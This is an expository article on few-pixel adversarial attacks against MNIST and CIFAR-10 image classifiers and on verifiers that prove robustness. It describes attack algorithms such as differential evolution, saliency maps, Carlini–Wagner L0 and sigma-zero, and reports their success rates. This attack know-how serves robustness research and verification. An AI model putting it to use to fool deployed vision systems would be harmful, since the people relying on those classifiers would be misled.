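Most positions produced at least one flip, but the same few images flipped each time. A 1 turned into a 3 when a single white dot was added in the top row, well away from the digit. Trencseni did not try greys or black, although the third pixel in the four-pixel example has to be black, so the true number of exposed images for that network is at least 69 and may be higher. The usual formula gives a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points, which accounts for the choice of images but not the choice of network.

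### Picking pixels at random

The term "critical pixel" comes from *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016). The paper's first attack takes an image, a strength p and a number of trials. Each trial picks a pixel at random and replaces its value with p or −p, whichever has the same sign as the old value. A trial succeeds if the label is then wrong, and the attack succeeds if any trial does. The share of trials that succeed estimates the share of the image's pixels that are critical at that strength.

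The attack ran half as many trials as the image has pixels, or 392 for an MNIST digit. Because it may pick the same pixel twice, 392 trials reach only about 39% of the pixels on average, which is also the chance of finding a digit's only critical pixel. If a digit has five critical pixels, the chance of finding at least one is about 92%. Random picking is therefore reasonable for finding common weaknesses, but it is a poor way to show that an image has none. It is also hard to justify on MNIST, where trying all 784 positions once takes only twice as many trials.

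Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ran the attack on two convolutional designs, Network-in-Network and VGG, using 1,000 random test images from each of several datasets. They set p to 1, 5, 10 and 100, and counted only images that the network had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels were critical at p = 100. MNIST had fewer critical pixels, but the paper plots the MNIST single-pixel rates without giving the numbers. The 91% and 93% error rates it reports for MNIST come from a second attack, which changed about 17 pixels per successful image.

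Even the plotted rates don't apply to valid digit images. A strength of 100 is far outside the range of any image, as the paper acknowledges, and a network that multiplies a pixel by a weight has no built-in protection against a value that large.

The paper's explanation for the lower MNIST rates is that most of a digit's pixels are background and matter less. The rule for changing a pixel suggests another explanation. The attack works on normalised images, in which black is usually below 0. In Trencseni's code, black is −0.42 and white is 2.82. If the 2016 experiments used similar normalisation, p = 1 would turn a white pixel mid-grey and a blank pixel to −1, which is darker than the normal black. Because the rule keeps each pixel's sign, no value of p would put a white dot on the background, whereas white dots flipped the labels of Trencseni's 69 images.

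### Differential evolution

The best-known single-pixel attack, from *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), uses an evolutionary search. The paper worked with colour photographs, for which testing every possible change is impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take any of about 16.8 million colours, which makes about 17 billion single-pixel changes.

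The attack needs the classifier's probabilities as well as its label. Each candidate change consists of five numbers: two coordinates for the position and three for the new red, green and blue values. The attack begins with 400 random candidates, applies each to the image, and records the class probability it is meant to raise or lower. In each round, it makes 400 new candidates by combining old ones. A new candidate replaces the old one with the same index if it moves that probability further in the intended direction. The attack stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if the probability passes a set threshold.

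Differential evolution takes its name from the step that combines three existing candidates, a, b and c, into a new one, a + F(b − c), with F = 0.5 in this attack. (The paper prints a plus sign between b and c, but the standard rule subtracts.) For MNIST, each candidate would need only a row, a column and a grey value. From a = (10, 12, 0.8), b = (14, 9, 0.9) and c = (12, 15, 0.3), the step would produce (11, 9, 1.1), and the program would then have to reduce the grey value to the maximum of 1.

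Early on, the candidates differ widely, so the search jumps around the image. As the better candidates take over, the differences shrink and the search concentrates on a few places. The search doesn't need a gradient, but it works better when nearby pixels with similar colours have similar effects. If changing the neighbours of a lone critical pixel has no effect, nothing guides the search towards that pixel.

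The full 100 rounds take about 40,000 classifications. On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues report averages of 12,400 to 20,000, depending on the network. A failed run doesn't prove that no single pixel can flip the label, and they expect that more rounds or more candidates would raise their success rates. The method makes little sense for an MNIST digit, since the full run takes 25 times as many classifications as trying black and white at every pixel and may still miss a pixel that the simple search would find.

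Evolution flipped the labels of more images than random search, which made random changes to random pixels. On three networks, evolution flipped the label on 68.71%, 72.85% and 63.53% of images, compared with 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% for random search. Whether the comparison was fair depends on how many attempts each method had, and the paper is inconsistent about this. One sentence gives random search 100 tries per image, and another says that both methods had 80,000 evaluations.

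### The success rates and their conditions

People often quote the figure of 68.36% from this work. It is the average over the three networks in the first row below.

| Images | All-convolutional network | Network-in-Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle's CIFAR-10 test set | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Original CIFAR-10 test set | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

Each entry comes from 500 random images from the version of the test set on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. That version has 300,000 images, including some that are rotated, blurred or clipped, or have stray bad pixels. The sample also included images that the networks already got wrong. When Su and colleagues used only correctly classified images from the original test set, the average fell to about 30%.

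The altered images in the Kaggle set are a more likely cause of this fall than initial errors or the scoring method, though the networks also differed slightly between the two tests. Initial errors can't explain most of the fall. The networks were about 87% accurate on the Kaggle set, so even if every image they misclassified before the attack counted as a success, the rate among the remaining images would be about 64%. The Kaggle test counted an image as flipped if any of nine attacks, one aimed at each wrong class, succeeded. On the original set, this method and a direct untargeted attack gave results that differed by about three points at most. A later study, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), kept the same evolutionary settings but counted only images that were classified correctly before the attack.

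For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the rate was 16.04%, measured on 150 images and one network, AlexNet, which classified 57% of images correctly. With so few images, the uncertainty is about six percentage points either way. The search used the same number of evaluations as before on images with 50 times as many pixels, so it tried a much smaller share of the possible changes.

Su and colleagues did not test MNIST, and there is good reason not to apply their success rates to it. Changing one colour pixel changes three numbers. Their successful CIFAR-10 attacks changed each colour channel by 123 to 145 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. Added over three channels and divided by 255, that is an average ℓ1 size of 1.4 to 1.7, which is larger than any single-pixel attack on MNIST can be, because a grey pixel can change by at most 1.

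The images and the networks differ too. Digits are easier to tell apart than cats and dogs, and a network with 99% accuracy probably has wider margins on most of its images than one with 87%. Trencseni's 0.7% fits this, but he tried only white pixels, a different attack from the one that gave 23% to 35% on the original CIFAR-10 set. Results for other kinds of attack can't substitute for one-pixel results either, because, as *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* points out, a network may be vulnerable to the usual attacks and not to one-pixel attacks, or the reverse.

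### Work up to 2026

The figures above date from 2016 to 2019, and later research has mostly followed the same pattern. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) selected 32 studies from a search up to February 2026. Differential evolution is still the most common method. They take this as a sign of wide use, not superiority, because the studies' data and networks differ too much for comparison. Most of the studies rely on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Almost none gives standardised results for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and are now common, so the published rates describe convolutional networks.

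The newer methods mainly speed up the search or reduce the number of queries it needs. Morshed and colleagues list one variant that runs up to 57 times faster, and another that estimates slopes from small trial changes and needs about half as many queries on larger networks. They also list studies that return to exhaustive search, including one that runs the trials in parallel on graphics processors. Using fewer queries matters when images are large or when a remote system limits queries, but a researcher with an MNIST network on their own computer can try every pixel.

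## How few pixels attacks need on MNIST

In Trencseni's search, a single white dot flipped the label of only 0.7% of the correctly classified digits. To flip the others, an attacker probably has to change several pixels, chosen as a group.

### Why several pixels are harder to choose than one

The 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs, 80 million triples, 15.6 billion sets of four and about 2 × 10²² sets of ten. The attacker also has to pick a value for each pixel. If the only choices are black and white, testing every pair on one digit takes up to 1.2 million classifications, and testing every triple takes up to 640 million.

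A linear classifier avoids this problem because its pixels' effects add up. The attacker ranks the pixels by slope times room and takes them from the top until the total drop exceeds the margin. If the margin in the four-pixel example were 1.5 instead of 0.9, changing the third pixel would lower it by 1.0 and changing the second would lower it by 0.6, which together would flip the label. With ten digits, the attacker makes one such list for each of the nine rival digits and uses the shortest.

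In a network, pixels can interact. Suppose that two blank pixels have values a and b, and that

margin = 0.5 − max(0, a + b − 1).

Raising either pixel alone to 1 leaves the margin at 0.5. Raising both brings it to −0.5 and flips the label, yet ranking pixels by their separate effects would put both last. With max pooling, separate effects can instead overstate the combined effect. If the margin is 0.5 − 0.4 × max(a, b), raising either pixel to 1 lowers it by 0.4, and raising both also lowers it by only 0.4.

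Measurements on colour photographs suggest that interactions between pixels may be the smaller difficulty. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the effect of swapping one changed pixel for another with the sum of the two separate effects, and finds correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. The slopes were much less reliable at predicting the effect of adding a pixel, with correlations of only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks. But a swap involves just two pixels while the rest stay fixed, so the swap correlations don't show how well twenty separate effects add up, and none of the networks classified digits.

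Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, state that finding the smallest set of pixels is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of pixels. Their proof only counts the steps of a grid search, so it doesn't show that other methods must also be slow. Practical attacks look for a small set without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

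### Growing the set two pixels at a time

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the saliency-map attack, which starts from the original image and changes pixels two at a time. The attack is targeted, so the attacker picks a wrong label in advance.

Each round begins by computing the slopes of all ten class scores with respect to all 784 pixels. Raising a good pixel should increase the target's score and lower the sum of the other nine scores. Few pixels do both. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, so it narrowly fails the second condition. Another has slopes of −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Added together, the two pixels have slopes of 4.5 and −5.9 and meet both conditions.

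The attack therefore adds up the slopes for every pair of available pixels, discards the pairs that fail either condition, and scores the rest by multiplying the two sums and ignoring the sign. The pair above scores 26.55. The attack sets both pixels of the best pair to 1, removes them from the list and recomputes the slopes on the altered image. It stops when the network outputs the target label or 112 pixels have changed.

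Scoring pixels in pairs does not catch interactions between them. In the a + b example, both pixels start with a slope of zero, so their slopes also sum to zero. The attack can respond to an interaction only in the next round, after it has changed some pixels and recomputed the slopes.

Several features of the method can inflate the number of pixels it changes. It never undoes a change, even if later changes make it unnecessary. The score does not account for how far a pixel can still move, so a pixel that starts at 0.9 can use up one of the 112 allowed changes while moving by only 0.1. The sum over the other nine classes also gives a very unlikely class as much weight as a close competitor. Carlini and Wagner point out that the attack will not select a pixel that raises the target's score by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class's score by 15.

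Papernot and colleagues attacked 30,000 MNIST digits, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for every digit. With a limit of 112 changed pixels, 97.10% of the 270,000 attacks succeeded, and the successful ones changed 32 pixels on average. Including the failures raises the mean to about 35. A version that darkens pixels instead succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attacks. Its successful attacks changed 28 pixels on average, but that mean excludes the third of attacks that failed, so it doesn't show that darkening works better.

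The hardest labels to reach were 1 and 7, and the easiest were 0, 8 and 9. This makes sense because the attack can only add ink. Online participants correctly read about 90% of digits with up to 112 pixels changed, compared with 95% of unaltered digits. When more pixels were changed, they read 71% correctly.

### Shrinking the set from all pixels

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack instead starts by allowing changes to all 784 pixels, then rules out pixels one at a time.

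Each round runs their ℓ2 attack, which uses gradient descent to find a small change that produces the target label. The method then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by its gradient at the altered image. The pixel that contributes least is reset to its original value and frozen there. The next round searches again using only the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution to save time. When the ℓ2 attack fails, the method returns the last successful change.

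The slope matters here, as it did in choosing a single pixel. When Carlini and Wagner ignored the slope and froze the pixel with the smallest change, their attack changed about 1.5 times as many pixels.

This attack can use greys as well as white, can darken pixels, and readjusts every remaining pixel in each round. Its weakness is that it can't change a pixel again after freezing it. Carlini and Wagner describe the result as minimal but possibly not minimum, meaning that the attack has reduced the set of changed pixels, but a different, smaller set may exist elsewhere in the image. Even "minimal" depends on the ℓ2 attack, because the search ends after one failed run, which may have missed a change that would have worked.

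"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" tested its L0 attack on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, using a convolutional network with 99.5% accuracy. The attack produced every target label it tried, changing 16 pixels on average when the wrong label was chosen at random. On the same network and images, the saliency-map attack changed an average of 56 pixels when it used the class scores and 45 when it used the probabilities. For the hardest of the nine wrong labels, the L0 attack needed 33 pixels on average, while the saliency-map attack needed 180 with class scores and 100 with probabilities.

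### Ranking pixels by their separate effects

Ruan and colleagues rank pixels without using the gradient. Their method sets each pixel in turn to a few evenly spaced grey levels, keeping the rest of the image unchanged, and records the largest fall in the network's confidence in the original label. A graphics processor can run these trials in large batches.

If the best single pixel flips the label, the search stops. Otherwise the method ranks the changes by their separate effects and applies the best two together, then the best three, and so on until the label flips. A final stage undoes changes that aren't needed to keep the wrong label. This removes pixels whose effects overlap, as in the max-pooling example. The final stage can't recover a pair of pixels that works only in combination, because the ranking will have put both near the bottom.

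The method can find such pairs by starting again and ranking pixels two at a time, then three at a time. With four grey levels per pixel, ranking all pairs on a full-size digit takes about 4.9 million classifications. For one digit that Ruan and colleagues chose as a bad case for their method, ranking single pixels took 27 pixel changes to flip the classification, while ranking pairs took three or four. That digit came from a set shrunk to 14×14 pixels, as did the average of 2.1 pixels they report as a measure of robustness, so neither result applies to ordinary MNIST images.

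They show selected full-size digits for which changing one to three pixels flips the label given by a network with 99.36% accuracy. In their chart of averages over 1,000 test images, the method changes about as many pixels as the Carlini–Wagner attack and fewer than the saliency-map attack. But they limited the Carlini–Wagner attack to 100 iterations, which may have raised its pixel count. Their method has a clearer advantage in speed, running about 100 times faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST.

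### Replacing the pixel count with a smooth function

Gradient descent can't minimise the number of changed pixels directly. Moving a pixel by 0.001 raises the count by 1, and moving it further adds nothing, so the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth function. If δᵢ is the change to pixel i, their approximate count is

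δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + δ₂²/(δ₂² + σ) + … + δ₇₈₄²/(δ₇₈₄² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a pixel, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The function has a useful slope for small changes, so gradient descent can push those changes towards zero. A smaller σ would approximate the true count more closely, but the slope would be useful over a narrower range.

The attack minimises the sum of two terms. One is based on the margin and drops to zero once the label is wrong. The other is the approximate count divided by 784. While the label is still right, the steps mainly lower the margin. After a flip, only the count is left to reduce. Each of the 1,000 iterations goes like this:

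1. Compute the gradient of the sum and divide it by its largest entry, so that the steepest pixel has a slope of 1 or −1.
2. Move every pixel against its slope by the slope times the step size, which starts at 1, and clip the result to between 0 and 1.
3. Return any pixel whose change is below a threshold, initially 0.3, to its original value.
4. Reduce the step size, then raise the threshold slightly if the label has flipped or lower it slightly if it hasn't.

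The attack keeps the smallest successful change it has found. The first iteration attempts to move the pixel with the steepest slope across its whole range, and the threshold keeps only changes to pixels that have at least 30% of that slope and enough room to move. Later iterations can both add and remove pixels, which neither the saliency-map attack nor the Carlini–Wagner attack can do freely. The threshold is essential, since Cinà and colleagues found that with the smooth count alone, the attack changed every input value slightly.

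One attack was tested on all 10,000 MNIST test images against two convolutional networks, CNN-DDN and CNN-Trades, both trained to resist ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The median number of changed pixels was 16 for CNN-DDN and 9 for CNN-Trades. By changing at most 24 pixels, the attack succeeded on 84% of images for CNN-DDN and 98% for CNN-Trades.

*A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) tests three general sparse optimisation methods against a network with no such defence, using the first 100 MNIST training images. The best method changed about 11 pixels on average, and the other two changed about 17 and 29.

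### The counts side by side

| Source | Year | Network | Goal | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 2015 | LeNet design, ordinary training | Targeted, all nine wrong labels | 32 (mean of successes) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2016 | Four convolutional layers, ordinary training | Targeted, easiest label | 8.5 (mean) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 2016 | Same | Targeted, random label | 16 (mean) |
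| Carlini and Wagner | 2016 | Same | Targeted, hardest label | 33 (mean) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 2018 | Four convolutional layers, ordinary training | Untargeted | 1 to 3 (selected examples) |
| Cinà and colleagues | 2024 | CNN-DDN, adversarial training | Untargeted | 16 (median) |
| Cinà and colleagues | 2024 | CNN-Trades, adversarial training | Untargeted | 9 (median) |
| *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* | 2025 | Four convolutional layers with sigmoid units | – | About 11 (mean) |

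The three Carlini–Wagner rows come from one attack, one network and one set of images, yet the count ranges from 8.5 to 33 depending on the choice of target, so the last column shouldn't be read as a record of progress. The 8.5 is the closest of the three to an untargeted result, because an untargeted attacker can also choose the easiest wrong label. It is slightly lower than σ-zero's 9, but it comes from a network with no defence, so it doesn't show that the older attack is stronger.

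The kind of average also matters. If five digits need 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 pixels, the median is 3 and the mean is 20. With a limit of 50 pixels, the attack fails on the last digit, and the mean of the successes is 2.5. Papernot and colleagues averaged successes under a limit of 112 pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted every success, however many pixels it took. This may partly explain why the saliency-map attack has a mean of 32 in the original paper and 45 or 56 in the rerun, although the networks and images also differ.

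### Why a better attack lowers the count

The number of pixels a successful attack changes is an upper bound on the number needed. If an attack flips a digit's classification by changing 16 pixels, fewer might also be enough for that digit and network. A count of 1 is certain to be the minimum, since a correctly classified digit needs at least one change. For larger counts, ruling out every smaller set of pixels takes a proof of the kind a verifier provides.

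Cinà and colleagues' results show how loose these bounds can be. On CNN-Trades, the best of the seven rival attacks in their main comparison needed a median of 18 pixels, twice as many as σ-zero. Anyone who tested the network with only that older attack would have thought it twice as robust to few-pixel changes as σ-zero showed it to be.

A weak attack can rank two networks' robustness in the wrong order. An attack that adds random noise to selected pixels needed a median of 27 pixels on CNN-DDN and 57 on CNN-Trades, so CNN-Trades looked much safer. The stronger σ-zero attack needed 16 and 9, reversing the order. Both attacks give valid upper bounds on the number of pixels needed, but the weaker attack's ranking reflects its own limitations more than the networks' robustness.

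The strongest attack depends on the network. On CNN-Trades, with a budget of 24 pixels, Sparse-RS, a random search that swaps pixels in and out and needs no gradient, flipped 98.92% of the digits. σ-zero flipped 98.11%, and the three other gradient-based attacks flipped only 62% to 68%. (Cinà and colleagues say that σ-zero lost only one of their 18 fixed-budget comparisons, on a CIFAR-10 network, but they overlook this narrow loss.) On CNN-DDN, σ-zero did better, flipping 83.71% compared with 79.54% for Sparse-RS. A careful evaluation would run both attacks on each image and keep the smaller successful change.

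Among attacks compared on the same MNIST networks, σ-zero has the lowest median pixel counts, but there is a good chance that they can fall further. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares σ-zero on robust CIFAR-10 networks with an ensemble of Sparse-RS and two gradient-based attacks. At fixed pixel budgets, σ-zero and another gradient-based attack failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as the ensemble did.

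The same work proposes a single attack that comes within one percentage point of the ensemble, or beats it, in 17 of 18 settings. The attack uses the gradient to choose candidate pixel swaps and whether to set each new pixel to its lowest or highest value. It then runs the network and keeps a swap only if the loss improves. When the attack accepted every candidate swap, the share of images whose classification did not change rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. The saliency-map attack accepts every pair of pixels it proposes, which may help explain its high pixel counts on MNIST.

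The experiments cover CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not MNIST, and part of σ-zero's disadvantage may come from testing on colour images. Cinà and colleagues designed σ-zero to change as few input values as possible, while the newer comparison counts changed pixels, each of which has three values in a colour image. MNIST's greyscale pixels have one value each, so the two counts are the same and the gap could be smaller there.

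## Proving that no change of a few pixels works

When an attack fails on a digit, either the digit is safe or the attack missed a change that would have worked. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a digit and a number of pixels, and either finds a change that flips the label or proves that none exists. On MNIST, the proof is fairly easy for one pixel and much harder for five.

### Checking one pixel over its whole range

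A single-pixel attack can change any of the 784 pixels, so a proof needs 784 checks. Each check covers every value of one pixel from 0 to 1, with the rest of the image fixed. Evaluating the margin at 0, 1 and every bend is enough for one pixel, but this method scales poorly to several. With two free pixels, the bends become lines across a square of possible values, and the lowest margin may lie at any point where those lines cross. Trying every grey level also scales poorly, because five free pixels with 256 levels each have 1.1 trillion combinations for every choice of five positions.

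Verifiers instead calculate a lower bound on the margin over the whole range. If the bound is above zero, no value in the range flips the label.

The units that replace negative sums with zero make this difficult. If a unit's sum stays positive over the range, the unit passes it on unchanged, and if the sum stays negative, the unit outputs zero. Both cases are linear. If the sum can have either sign, the verifier bounds the unit's output with one straight line below it and another above. It then works back from the margin to the pixels, using the lines in place of these units, to get a linear function that is never above the true margin and whose minimum is easy to find. This method is called linear bound propagation.

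The bound can be too pessimistic. Suppose that the margin depends on a pixel's value v like this:

margin(v) = 0.6 − v + 2 × max(0, v − 0.5).

The lowest margin is 0.1, at v = 0.5, so no value of v flips the label. But the unit's sum, v − 0.5, can be negative or positive, so the verifier has to use a line as a lower bound on the unit's output. With the line at zero, it can only prove that the margin is at least 0.6 − v, which falls to −0.4 at v = 1. With the line v − 0.5, it can only prove that the margin is at least v − 0.4, which is −0.4 at v = 0. Neither line proves that the label is safe.

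Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem. The unit is off below 0.5, where the margin is 0.6 − v, and on above 0.5, where the margin is v − 0.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 in both halves.

Verifiers use the same idea when a bound fails. They pass the case to a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver, which gives each undecided unit an on/off variable. The solver searches the combinations and discards whole groups when a bound shows that they can't contain a flip. Given enough time, it always finds a flip or proves that there is none, but a network with hundreds of undecided units may take far too long to check.

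### Exact counts for one pixel

Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen presented Calzone, a verifier for few-pixel attacks, at the SPLASH 2023 conference. Calzone is complete, meaning it always gives the right answer if it has enough time. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports Calzone's one-pixel results for five MNIST networks on the first 100 test images. The number of images that one pixel can flip is the number classified correctly minus the number that are safe.

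| Network | Correctly classified | Safe against any one-pixel change | One pixel can flip | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×200_PGD | 99 | 97 | 2 | 2.0% |
| ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 3 | 3.1% |
| ConvSmallPGD | 94 | 93 | 1 | 1.1% |
| ConvMedPGD | 99 | 94 | 5 | 5.1% |
| ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 3 | 3.1% |

The first network is fully connected, so every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The other four are convolutional. "PGD" marks adversarial training against an ℓ∞ attack.

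These counts cover every pixel value from 0 to 1, so they don't depend on an attacker's skill. They support the claim that few images are exposed to single-pixel attacks. All five shares are higher than the 0.7% that Trencseni found with white dots, possibly because his search left out greys and black and he used a different network. The first 100 test images also all come from the messier student half, so the share for the whole test set may be lower.

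A hundred images are too few to estimate a rate this small precisely. One flip among 94 digits is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. The differences between networks are also weak evidence when they amount to only one to four images.

### From 784 checks to trillions

For attacks that change more than one pixel, a verifier has to rule out a successful change to every set of pixels of the given size. Checking every set of exactly five, for example, also covers changes to fewer pixels, because some of the five may keep their original values.

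| Pixels that may change | Sets to check | Time at 1,000 checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | under a second |
| 2 | 306,936 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 80 million | 22 hours |
| 4 | 15.6 billion | 6 months |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 77 years |

These times are for one digit and assume an illustrative speed. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen consider it infeasible to check every set separately for more than two pixels. A practical verifier must cover many sets in one check.

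It is impossible to prove this the simplest way, by showing that the margin stays positive however all 784 pixels change. Such a proof would cover every smaller change too, but the pixels could then form any image, and a useful network doesn't give every image the same label.

### The top-t rule

A better bound uses the fact that only t pixels may change. In a linear classifier, the most that one pixel can lower the margin is the size of the margin's slope for that pixel times how far the pixel's value can move in the direction that lowers the margin. Changing t pixels can lower the margin by at most the sum of the t largest of these drops. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call this the top-t bound.

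In the four-pixel example, the largest drops in the margin that each pixel can cause are 0, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.125. Suppose a larger constant raises the starting margin from 0.9 to 1.65. Changing one pixel can lower it by at most 1.0, to 0.65. Changing two can lower it by at most 1.6, to 0.05, so no two-pixel change flips the label. A bound that let all four pixels change couldn't prove this, because together they could lower the margin by 1.725, to −0.075. To bound the effect of changing t pixels, the verifier only has to add the t largest drops, so it doesn't have to list every set of t pixels.

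In a network, the verifier applies the rule first to the sum inside each unit, to find the sum's range, and then to the margin. Tighter ranges leave fewer units undecided, and the lines for the units that remain undecided fit more closely. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give an example with three inputs, two of which may change, and try to prove that the output never falls below zero. Letting all three change gives a lower bound of −1, but the top-t rule gives 0.05, which completes the proof.

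The 2025 paper credits two papers from 2020 that used the rule for single-channel images with values between 0 and 1. It extends the rule to other ranges and to colour, and proves that it is as tight as any linear bound over the smallest convex set containing all the allowed changes.

Even so, the top-t bound is often too weak when it covers the whole image. With one pixel allowed to change, it proved 94 of the 97 safe digits for the fully connected network, but only 57 of 93 for ConvSmallPGD, 43 of 94 for ConvMedPGD, 36 of 95 for ConvSmall and none of the 94 for ConvBig. Each unit's range has to allow for the pixel that affects that unit most, and this pixel differs between units, so the calculation includes combinations of unit values that no single pixel could produce. Checking the 784 pixels separately avoids this problem.

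Any such proof also depends on the program that carries it out. In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) found that auto_LiRPA, a verification library that includes the top-t rule, marked some images as safe even though the team already had adversarial examples for them. The mathematics was sound, but the code treated every input as lying between 0 and 1, and the networks can take rescaled inputs with a different range.

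### Covering designs

A verifier can check blocks of k pixels, which are larger than the sets of t pixels an attacker may change but smaller than the whole image. If no change to the pixels in a block alters the label, then no change to a smaller set inside that block does either. To rule out every attack, the verifier needs a covering design, which is a collection of blocks chosen so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block.

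Deng and colleagues give a small example with pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. These form six pairs, and each pair is in at least one of three blocks: {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}. The verifier checks the three blocks instead of the six pairs. The pair {3, 7} is in two blocks, so the verifier covers it twice.

Sometimes the blocks cover every pair without duplication. For seven pixels, the blocks {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7} and {3, 5, 6} contain each of the 21 pairs exactly once.

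The saving grows quickly with block size. A block of 20 pixels contains 15,504 sets of five pixels, so covering all 2.4 trillion sets takes at least 157 million blocks. The minimum falls to 1.15 million with blocks of 50 pixels and to about 960 with blocks of 200. Real coverings need more blocks than this because some sets fall in more than one block.

Larger blocks are harder to prove safe, though. When a block fails, the verifier covers it with smaller blocks and tries those. If a block of only t pixels still fails, the MILP solver decides the case. A failed block therefore slows the verification but doesn't make the final answer wrong.

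### From Calzone to FocusBranch

Calzone combines covering designs with bounds that allow every pixel in a block to change. Before starting, it samples blocks of different sizes to estimate how often blocks of each size pass the check and how long the check takes. It then uses these estimates to choose the block sizes that should minimise the total time.

Its successor, CoVerD, comes from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024). CoVerD allows the blocks in its first covering to have different sizes. It predicts the mix of block sizes in several candidate coverings, estimates from this how much computation each would need, and uses the one that needs the least.

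Both programs compute looser bounds than necessary because they let every pixel in a block change, even when the block contains 200 pixels and only five may change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the top-t rule to CoVerD, so that its bounds let only t pixels in each block change. They tested the old and new bounds on random sets of up to 200 pixels, using three networks and one image for each. The new bound succeeded at least as often as the old one at every set size, so CoVerD could start with larger blocks. On the hardest benchmark for each network, the change made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

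FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, adds another way to divide up the problem. If five pixels may change, the program can fix pixel 300 as one of them and leave the other four free to be anywhere. The top-t rule then adds the largest drop from pixel 300 to the four largest drops among the other pixels. If the margin stays positive, this one calculation proves that no attack works on any of the 15.5 billion sets of five that contain pixel 300.

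If 784 such checks left only 30 pixels unresolved, any five-pixel change that alters the classification would have to lie within those 30. The program would next fix each of their 435 pairs and leave three pixels free, then go on to triples if necessary. For each digit, FocusBranch estimates from samples whether this approach or a covering design will be faster, and it can also combine them.

Deng and colleagues compared the verifiers on digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They first looked for flips with σ-zero, the attack that minimises a smooth pixel count, and excluded every image they knew could be flipped. At five pixels, 740 cases from 11 networks remained. Given half an hour per case, FocusBranch proved 641 safe, CoVerD with the top-t rule 375, and plain CoVerD 100. The time limit probably lowered CoVerD's totals, since its developers had allowed five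 hours per case.

FocusBranch's new way of dividing the problem helps mainly with fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch nearly always falls back on covering designs, and its advantage comes mostly from processing many blocks at once on a graphics processor. Without parallel processing, it proved 140 convolutional cases, while CoVerD with the top-t rule proved 155. Judging FocusBranch's ideas by its overall totals therefore overestimates how much they help on typical image classifiers.

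### Exact exposure rates

An attack gives a lower bound on the number of exposed digits, and a verifier gives an upper bound. If every correctly classified digit has either a known flip or a proof that none exists, the two bounds are equal and the count is exact.

FocusBranch settled every case for bcv2, a convolutional network with 3,604 units that classified 94 of 100 MNIST digits correctly. FocusBranch proved 84 of the 94 safe when three pixels may change, 74 when four may change and 67 when five may change. Deng and colleagues had already found pixel changes that flip the network's answer for all the others, so exactly 10, 20 and 27 of the 94 can be flipped at those three limits. For networks on which some cases ran out of time, the same subtraction gives a range instead of an exact count.

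| Network | Correctly classified | Three pixels can flip | Four pixels can flip | Five pixels can flip | Six pixels can flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfc1 | 99 | 8 | 17–18 | 31–52 | 40–86 |
| bcv1 | 98 | 11 | 17 | 25–29 | 34–49 |
| bcv2 | 94 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 32–39 |
| bcv3 | 99 | 9 | 14 | 23–27 | 31–58 |

The lower number in each range counts the digits known to flip, and the higher one adds the unresolved digits. Any digit that one or two pixels can flip is also in the three-pixel column, so a single pixel can flip at most 10 of bcv2's 94 digits.

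The earlier one-pixel counts narrow this down further. The network that Deng and colleagues call bcv2 is almost certainly ConvSmallPGD. Both papers take these networks from the CoVerD study, and they report the same number of correctly classified images for each of the six networks that both tested on 100 images. This agreement also suggests that both used the first 100 test images, although Deng and colleagues don't say how they chose theirs. If the network and images are the same, one pixel can flip exactly 1 of the 94 digits.

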